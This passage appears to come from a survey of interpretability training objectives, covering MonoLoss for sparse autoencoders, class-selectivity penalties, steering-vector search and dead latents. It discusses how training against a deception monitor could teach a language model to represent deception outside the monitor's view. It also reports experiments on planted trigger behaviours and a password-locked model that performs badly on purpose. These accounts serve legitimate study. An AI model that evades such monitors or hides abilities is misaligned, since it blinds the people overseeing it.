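MonoLoss needs neither concept labels nor templates. It is based on MonoScore, the average similarity between the pictures that activate a unit, weighted by how strongly they activate it. The obstacle was the amount of computation MonoScore required, since 65,536 pictures make over two billion pairs.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same score without comparing any pairs. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's rescaled activation for picture $n$, and $h_n$ the image encoder's vector for that picture, scaled to length 1. One pass through the pictures gives three running totals:

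$$u = \sum_n \tilde a_n, \qquad v = \sum_n \tilde a_n^2, \qquad w = \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n.$$

The squared length of $w$ contains every pair of pictures twice and every picture once with itself. The self-comparisons add up to $v$, because each $h_n$ has length 1. Subtracting them and halving the rest leaves the weighted sum of similarities over all pairs. The same argument applied to $u^2$ gives the sum of the weights, so

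$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v}.$$

In the earlier example with two parrots, a ruler and a beach, the activations were 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Then $u = 2.5$, $v = 2.25$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 4.45$, which gives 2.2/4 = 0.55, as before. For 65,536 pictures, the computation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

The new loss is 1 minus the average MonoScore over a batch,

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \left(1 - \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \mathrm{MS}_k\right),$$

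where $K$ contains the units that were active enough in the batch to have a score. It added about 4% to the training time of an SAE.

We can see what this rewards by differentiating the score with respect to one activation. Leaving aside the rescaling,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{MS}}{\partial \tilde a_n} = \frac{\sum_{m \neq n} \tilde a_m (s_{nm} - \mathrm{MS})}{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j},$$

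where $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$. Raising the unit's activation on a picture pays if the picture resembles the unit's other pictures more than they resemble each other on average. In the example, the derivative is −0.35 for the ruler and about +0.09 for each parrot.

The similarity a picture needs to avoid lowering the score rises as the unit improves. Once the ruler is removed, the score is 0.9, so activating on a finch with a similarity of 0.7 to both parrots now lowers it. A unit for birds in general would score higher if it responded only to parrots. MonoLoss therefore removes unrelated pictures first, then related pictures that are less similar to the rest.

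### What MonoLoss did to SAEs

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four SAE designs on the features of three frozen image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP2 (another model trained on pictures and text) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled pictures. They used two datasets, and every SAE had 8,192 latents.

MonoScore rose in every combination but one. For the BatchTopK design, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, it rose from 0.361 to 0.514 with CLIP on one dataset and from 0.245 to 0.646 with the ViT on the other. The exception was a plain ReLU SAE on SigLIP2, where the score fell from 0.410 to 0.406.

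With BatchTopK, reconstruction $R^2$ fell by less than a percentage point for CLIP and SigLIP2. A few other combinations of encoder and SAE design reconstructed slightly better with the loss. Accuracy fell most for the ViT among the encoders and for the plain ReLU SAE among the designs.

Since training targets MonoScore directly, a higher MonoScore is weak evidence of success. Class purity, the share of activating pictures from a latent's most common class, is stronger evidence, because the loss uses no class labels. It rose in all 12 combinations:

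| SAE design | CLIP | SigLIP2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.152 → 0.723 |
| TopK | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.128 → 0.431 |
| JumpReLU | 0.208 → 0.446 | 0.249 → 0.337 | 0.287 → 0.609 |
| Plain ReLU | 0.002 → 0.007 | 0.037 → 0.077 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

The largest gain, from 0.152 to 0.723, is impressive, but it came from an encoder trained on labelled classes. Its features probably already group pictures by class, so latents that respond to similar pictures will tend to match a class.

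The plain ReLU SAEs show that MonoLoss can do little when the design doesn't limit how often latents fire. The test set has 50 pictures of each class, so a latent that fires for half of its 50,000 pictures can't have a purity above 0.002. Latents like that respond to almost everything, and the loss barely changed them. On SigLIP2, the plain ReLU SAE's purity doubled while its MonoScore fell, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. A MonoScore of about 0.4 with a purity of 0.04 suggests that much of the score reflects a general resemblance between pictures rather than a shared concept.

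With stronger MonoLoss, more of the lowest-ranked latents dropped out altogether and scored zero. At the strongest setting on SigLIP2, nearly 40% of them did. The loss averages only over active latents, so it does nothing to keep a latent in use. The published averages do count these zeros, so the gains don't come simply from leaving bad latents out. But the remaining latents have to cover everything the SAE represents, and the purity figures, which include only active latents, don't show whether they do.

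### A purer unit or a narrower one

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to fine-tune two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and CLIP. When they applied it directly to the last layer, the network overfitted to a fixed set of images that kept the score high. They solved this by adding a linear layer before the classifier and applying MonoLoss to that layer's outputs. This limits what the method explains, because the readable units are in the new layer and the original network's units may be as mixed as before.

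Accuracy rose slightly in all six comparisons at the best of four settings. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 went from 80.34% to 80.93% at the strongest setting but was slightly below the baseline at the three weaker ones. The best gains in the other five comparisons were between 0.07 and 0.43 percentage points. Gains this small could be chance, but they suggest that the loss did no harm.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared two units with the same MonoScore rank, from ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The unit from the ordinary network had a positive activation for 2,837 pictures, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. The unit from the MonoLoss network had one for only 73, and the examples shown were all horses. These are different units from different networks, so the comparison doesn't show one unit becoming more selective, but other pairs differed in the same way. In two comparisons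 with CLIP, the counts were 5,170 against 206 and 6,181 against 51.

The set of 73 horses is very pure, but even the smaller of CIFAR-10's two standard splits contains 1,000 horses, so the unit misses more than 90% of them. It could be detecting a real property that few horses share, such as a particular pose, or it could be responding to an arbitrary group of similar photographs. If someone labelled the unit "horse", the label would be correct whenever the unit fired, but an image that didn't activate it could still show a horse.

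Purity has the same problem. Replacing one perfect detector of dogs in general with a detector for each of ImageNet's 120 or so breeds would raise purity from less than 0.01 to 1. This would sometimes be an improvement, but a network that had lost the general concept of a dog would be harder to understand in at least one way.

Reporting recall as well, the share of a concept's pictures that activate the unit, would be a simple check. The horse unit's recall is at most 7%. Computing MonoScore with an image encoder that was not used in training would also help.

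### Raising and lowering class selectivity

If units that respond to one thing helped networks work well, rewarding them should improve accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this for class selectivity. For each unit, they compared its average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

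A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else has an index of 0.5. Doubling its activations doesn't change the index, and adding 10 to them lowers it to 0.03. Larger weights therefore can't raise an activation reward based on this index, and larger biases lower it.

They added $-\alpha$ times the average index to the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. They exempted the output layer because it has to be selective to work. They trained 20 networks at each setting. The table gives results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet.

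| Setting | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = -1$ | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = -3$ | 0.12 | about the same as with no extra term |
| Reward, $\alpha = 5$ | higher than 0.35 | about 25% |

Every positive value they tried, even the smallest, reduced accuracy significantly. The penalty improved accuracy up to a point, though not in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. There, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about two percentage points.

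These results are a warning that making units readable may hurt performance, but a unit can have one meaning without being selective for one class. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are vehicles. A unit that outputs 1 for every vehicle and 0 for every animal is easy to name, yet its selectivity index is only (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. Rewarding selectivity would push it to respond to only one kind of vehicle. Most layers need features that several classes share, like wheels or fur, so it is not surprising that removing them hurts performance.

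This may be part of why MonoLoss seemed harmless. It compares pictures rather than labels. In the fine-tuning experiments, it also acted on only one layer, added to a network that already worked, while Leavitt and Morcos applied their term to all the convolutional layers. The choice of layers alone can't explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied the term to only the first three layers or only the last three.

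### Training a language model to suit its SAE

So far, the SAEs have studied a finished encoder. Härle and colleagues also kept to this arrangement for text. They trained SAEs on a language model's activations with an added loss that ties chosen latents to labelled concepts. But one can also train the language model and the SAE together, so that the model itself becomes easier to decompose. A simple version of the objective is

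$$L_{\text{model}} + \lambda \left( \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i |z_i| \right),$$

where $h$ is a layer's activation vector, $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $z_i$ are the latents. The last term penalises activity, so the scaling loophole works in reverse. If the model divides $h$ by 10 and later layers compensate, the reconstruction error falls by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10, although nothing has become clearer. Dividing the error by the variance of $h$, and measuring the latents on the same scale, would remove this profit.

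Other shortcuts are harder to block. The model could improve the SAE's scores by no longer representing rare features, which are difficult to reconstruct, or by moving them to a layer without an SAE.

Joint training could also spread the SAE's faults to the model. When the model is frozen, splitting off a latent for red triangles only adds a misleading entry to the dictionary. In joint training, the model is rewarded for representing red triangles separately from red things and triangular things, so a property that used to be general becomes a set of special cases. The representation would be sparser and possibly easier to label, but closer to the fractured organisation that Kumar and colleagues describe.

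To test whether the model had really improved, one could freeze it after training, fit a new SAE of a different design to it, and compare the results with those from an ordinary model of equal ability. The comparison should include layers that the regularisation didn't cover.

### Whether to train on interpretability signals

Chen and colleagues argue for shaping the network during training. Methods that examine a finished network assume that its concepts lie in separate, easily found directions, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect this. If the network's organisation is the problem, better tools for reading it will be of limited help. Shaping the network also need not reduce accuracy much, as concept whitening shows.

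The main objection is that a measure loses much of its value as evidence once training has optimised it. In the MonoLoss experiments, this produced a few overfitted units. It would matter far more for a safety monitor. Suppose engineers find a direction that is active when a language model is about to deceive someone, and they train the model to keep that activation low. The activation can fall because the model no longer deceives people, or because it now represents deception in a direction that the monitor doesn't cover. The training signal is the same in both cases. In the second case, the monitor would give a reassuring reading even when the model was about to deceive someone.

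How serious this is depends on what the signal can change. When MonoLoss trains an SAE on a frozen encoder, the worst outcome is a bad dictionary, and the encoder can still be tested in other ways. Concept whitening uses its labels only to rotate the axes. In interpretable CNNs, MonoLoss fine-tuning and joint training with an SAE, the signal can change the network's own features, so the network could learn features that seem readable but are not.

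Leavitt and Morcos tested a harmless case of whether networks hide what training penalises. A network could satisfy their penalty by rotating its class-selective features away from individual units, which would then look unselective while combinations of units stayed as selective as before. But the most selective combinations they could find also became less selective as the penalty grew, and a similarity measure that ignores rotation also indicated that the representations had changed. So in most of the network, the penalty reduced selectivity instead of hiding it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations were about as selective under a strong penalty as under none. Those layers are closest to the output, where the network must distinguish the classes.

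## Activation rewards that search a finished network for features

A network cannot learn to hide its features while its weights stay fixed. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes only the input. Other methods change the activations partway through the network, or train a separate dictionary to describe them, and may find directions that match the network's features better than its units do.

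### Pushing on one layer and measuring another

A language model keeps a vector of activations for each token, and each layer adds to it. Researchers can steer the model by adding a vector of their own at one layer and letting the later layers run as usual. They usually choose a behaviour first, such as politeness, and then look for a vector that produces it. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) searched without first choosing a behaviour, looking for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the activations at a later layer as much as possible.

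In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R} \; \sum_{i,t} \lVert h_{i,t}(v) - h_{i,t}(0) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_{i,t}(v)$ is the later layer's activation vector at token $t$ of prompt $i$ when $v$ is added, and $h_{i,t}(0)$ is the same vector without steering. Gradient ascent adjusts $v$. One prompt can be enough.

Fixing the length of $v$ at $R$ stops the search from raising the reward by making $v$ longer. If $R$ is too small, the text hardly changes, and if $R$ is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a range in between where the text was different but still fluent. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, they can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

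### When one feature beats a mixture

The objective has no term for single features, so it isn't obvious why the search should find them. Suppose two features respond to perpendicular directions in the early layer and write to perpendicular directions in the later one. A vector of length 1 can push by 1 along one input direction or by 0.71 along each. The better choice depends on how a feature's response grows with the size of the push, $x$.

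| Response to a push of $x$ | Reward for pushing one feature | Reward for pushing both |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ (proportional) | 1 | 1 |
| $x^2$ (accelerating) | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ (levelling off) | 1 | 1.41 |

When the response accelerates, the reward is again a fourth power, because the objective squares a response that is already a square. When the response is proportional, the reward has the same problem with rotation as squared activations. The response of a feature that switches on only above some threshold might accelerate at first and level off later, so $R$ would affect both whether the search finds single features and whether the text is fluent.

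### What the vectors did

Mack and Turner judged their vectors mostly by reading the model's answers. They trained 32 vectors on a single prompt for Qwen-14B-Chat, and most only made the model reword its usual answer. Of the four they examined closely, one made the model interpret ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, the model gave instructions for the game. Another vector did the same for Dungeons & Dragons.

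The Minecraft vector also caused a factual error. With it, the model recommended taming a wolf with fish, which doesn't work in the game, whereas the model without the vector correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft by name.

Mack and Turner ran a more objective test on a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B. They gave it an arithmetic prompt that encouraged it to answer without showing its working. Seven of 32 vectors made it reason step by step. One of these raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%, so the vector's effect was not limited to the training prompt.

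Mack and Turner also planted behaviours in two versions of this model. If the first sum in a problem was 0 + 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0 + 1, the model repeated a hostile phrase. They then trained 100 vectors per version on one ordinary problem. Two vectors triggered the cheese statement in the base version and one did in the chat version, while three and two, respectively, triggered the hostile phrase. The search found behaviours that the prompt would not normally trigger, although Mack and Turner tuned its settings by hand. It missed a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working after one particular sum.

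*ARENA4.0 Capstone* is a four-day replication by two self-described newcomers to the field. They trained 128 vectors on the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Three made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two made it respond like a crisis helpline, even to a question about the nearest airport. The replicators found no Minecraft vector and note that the method can produce many meaningless ones. Coherence began to fall when $R$ passed 0.55, and by about 0.9 most answers were nonsense.

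*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* rewarded changes in the model's output instead of its activations. It trained 20 sets of small weight changes to move Qwen1.5-14B's predictions away from their usual values while keeping them confident, then extracted a vector from each set. Another language model described how the weight changes and the vectors altered the model's answers, and each vector's score was the similarity between the two descriptions. Five vectors counted as successes, including ones for empathy, preachiness and asking follow-up questions. But the score alone is a poor guide to whether a vector works. The scores ranged only from about 0.71 to 0.86, and a vector extracted from weight changes that made the model rude scored 0.80 without reproducing the rudeness.

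### Learning hundreds of vectors at once

Searching for one vector at a time is slow. Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, learns hundreds together by fitting a small network to the later layer's response. If $\Delta(v)$ is the average change caused by adding a vector of length $R$ in direction $v$, the method approximates it as

$$\Delta(v) \approx \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot v)\, u_\ell.$$

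Each hidden unit $\ell$ of the small network has an input direction $v_\ell$, which serves as a steering vector, and an output direction $u_\ell$, which describes the resulting change. The strength $\alpha_\ell$ sets the size of the effect.

Deep causal transcoding is named after transcoders. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes transcoders as networks that approximate what one component of a model does to its input, using a few active latents at a time. Deep causal transcoding instead models the response of about ten consecutive layers to added vectors.

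The choice of $\sigma$ determines which features the method can separate. With $\sigma(x) = x$, it finds the singular vectors of the layers' linear response, which are guaranteed to match the true directions only if these are exactly perpendicular. Mack recommends $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$, which also uses the nonlinear part of the response and allows directions that are not perpendicular. For this version, each round of training has four steps:

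1. Make the current input directions perpendicular to each other.
2. Add each one to the early layer and record the change in the later layer. This becomes its new output direction.
3. Find the gradient that would most increase the change along the previous output direction. This becomes the new input direction.
4. Rescale all directions to length 1.

This method resembles the match, stretch and project method for fourth powers, which also replaces the weights with their gradient in every round. But here the step that makes the directions perpendicular comes before the update, so the final directions can overlap. On a model with 7 billion weights, this method learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds.

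Mack tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. Accuracy was 3% without the password and 65% with it. The best of 512 vectors, chosen using 32 questions, raised accuracy without the password to 23% on 100 new questions. This is good evidence that the search found something related to the hidden ability, but it doesn't show how many of the other 511 vectors were meaningful.

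### A feature or a disturbance

The argument for treating these vectors as features is that most directions have little effect. Random vectors of the same length as the interesting ones usually just reworded the model's output or left it unchanged. Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie partly along directions that later layers use.

But the objective rewards any large change, including a harmful one, and a network can respond strongly to activations that it would never produce by itself. Similarly, dividing a camera's brightness reading by zero would have a large effect on any program that used the reading, but the result would not be a feature of the scene.

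In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler began with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. He then searched for perpendicular vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later. Roughly the first 800 also produced code. The original vector had a length of 7, but the new ones had lengths of about 20, and those he shortened to 7 no longer worked.

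These could still reflect a single feature. Suppose the model writes code whenever the push along one direction, $d$, exceeds 0.5. If 800 mutually perpendicular vectors all make the same angle with $d$, the cosine of that angle can be as high as $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. Each vector then pushes 0.71 along $d$ at length 20, which is enough to produce code, but only 0.25 at length 7.

On this account, the average of 20 such vectors should also work, because its component along $d$ is still 0.71. But the average of the first 20 produced no code in the experiment. This counts against a single shared direction, at least if the effect is close to linear, though the experiment used only one prompt.

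Goldman-Wetzler considers two other explanations. The model may store common features redundantly, or the vectors may exploit its reaction to abnormal activations. He found far fewer vectors that made the model write like an alien species or set science problems, though one might expect equal numbers for every behaviour if abnormality were the whole explanation. He suggests letting the model write code normally and checking whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its activations. The same check would help with Mack and Turner's vectors, since steered answers show only what a direction can cause, not what normally activates it.

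An effect on the output is also weak evidence when the threshold is low. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found 328 latents in an SAE with estimated effects on a language model above a fixed threshold. When random perpendicular directions replaced the SAE's learned decoder directions, 225 latents still exceeded the threshold.

A vector's effects can also differ between prompts. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average but are unreliable for many behaviours. A vector found from one prompt therefore needs testing on many others before anyone labels it.

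### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A perturbation search needs very little data and can find a behaviour that its prompts never trigger. An SAE needs a large dataset, and its training doesn't reward representing features absent from that dataset. But researchers can check when each SAE latent fires on ordinary text and use this to try to describe it. Mack and Turner present the methods as complementary and did not run an SAE on the same tasks.

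A fair comparison would also have to control for the size of the effect. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that features trained for reconstruction may be of little use for steering. It compares steering methods at settings that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Without this control, a vector could appear to represent a behaviour better just because it changes the output more.

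Some evidence from known features suggests that modelling a network's effects works better than reconstructing its activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a language model in which part of each layer outputs a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active unit. An SAE learned to reconstruct these outputs, while a transcoder learned to predict them from the inputs. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and the average cosine between the true vectors and their closest matches was 53% higher.

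This supports the general idea behind deep causal transcoding, but the test used an ordinary transcoder on one component. Predicting how ten layers respond to artificial vectors is much harder, and the true features there are unknown. The planted behaviours remain the most direct test of perturbation search, though they show only whether the search can trigger a known behaviour, not whether it recovers the right direction.

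### Latents that never fire

SAEs also don't change the network being studied, but their own training can include an activation reward. Many latents stop firing early in training and then get no gradient to reactivate them, like the inactive ReLU unit in the camera example. Researchers call these latents dead. According to a February 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability notes, the usual penalty on activation makes latents go dead before they learn a useful direction.

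*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids that penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each input. Latents can still die if they are never among the largest. The paper counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, and up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

They start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. If $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat x$ the SAE's reconstruction, the error is $e = x - \hat x$. AuxK takes the dead latents that come closest to firing, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct this error:

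$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the dead latents' reconstruction and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. Suppose $x$ is (3, 1) and the live latents reconstruct (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5 lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.45. Raising its strength to 0.8 lowers the error to 0.36, but any further increase raises it again. AuxK therefore rewards a dead latent for firing only as far as this reduces the error left by the live latents.

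Anthropic's later method is closer to a plain activation reward. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, use latents that output their sum $a_i$ if it exceeds a threshold $\tau_i$, and 0 otherwise. They add a penalty on latents that don't fire:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\tau_i - a_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. (The printed formula uses the latent's output in place of $a_i$, but the name "pre-act loss" implies the sum before the threshold.) With a threshold of 1, a latent with a sum of −4 gets a penalty proportional to 5, and a latent with a sum of 2 gets none. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ means that the SAE can't escape the penalty by shrinking a latent's threshold and sum while lengthening its decoder direction to compensate.

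For an inactive latent, this penalty pushes the encoder weights towards every input alike, so it contains no information about which features the SAE is missing. Once the latent fires, the reconstruction error can start to shape it. The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003, partly because a rare latent is inactive on almost every input and so is pushed almost all the time. Conerly and colleagues also set the initial biases so that, in an SAE with a million latents, each starts active on about 1% of inputs.

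They call the penalty "extremely helpful" against dead latents but don't report the share of latents that were dead before and after. The available figures come from different SAEs, so they are only a rough guide. The figure for 34 million latents comes from Templeton and colleagues, as reported by Gao and colleagues.

| SAE | Measure against dead latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million latents, on GPT-2 small | None | Up to 90% |
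| 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues | Not stated by Gao and colleagues | About 65% |
| 16 million latents, on GPT-4 | Parallel starting weights and AuxK | 7% |

### Revived or merely active

An SAE can easily have few dead latents without learning anything. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, replacing a trained encoder with a random one made nearly all of the SAE's latents active. The random encoder also did better on the test for an effect on the model, with 3,040 latents passing, compared with 328 for the trained encoder.

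Gao and colleagues tested more than whether latents were active. They found that larger SAEs generally had latents that were easier to explain with simple text patterns and that affected fewer of the model's predictions when removed. They also checked whether the SAEs contained latents for 61 known properties, such as sentiment. This last test uses only the best latent for each property, so millions of meaningless latents would not lower the score. None of the tests scores revived latents separately, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many activations, especially in the GPT-4 SAE, are "not yet adequately monosemantic".

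AuxK gives revived latents a useful starting point, but the error they learn from may not contain clean features. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the reconstruction error, the fit improved if they assumed some error would remain no matter how large the SAE became. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could be one reason. Latents trained on such noise would reduce the error slightly without representing anything meaningful. Other revived latents might split a feature that a live latent already represents.

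A revived latent may also fire too rarely to check. If it activates once in 10 million tokens, collecting 100 examples takes about a billion tokens.

Synthetic data would avoid this problem, because the features are known and can be made as common as needed. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* includes a test of this kind, though not of either revival loss. Standard SAEs were trained on data built from 500 features in 64 dimensions, and 50 of the features affected the output. In 24 runs, the SAEs recovered none of those 50, even when a cosine of 0.3 counted as a match. This is surprisingly poor, because about one random direction in 130 has a cosine that high with any given direction in 64 dimensions, so several hundred random latents should match most of the features by chance. The result may therefore reflect how the test selected latents for comparison as much as what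 the SAEs learned.

A better experiment would train SAEs on the same synthetic data with AuxK, with Anthropic's penalty and with neither, and record which latents died and came back. Researchers could then compare the revived latents with the true features, and with latents that never died but fired equally often.
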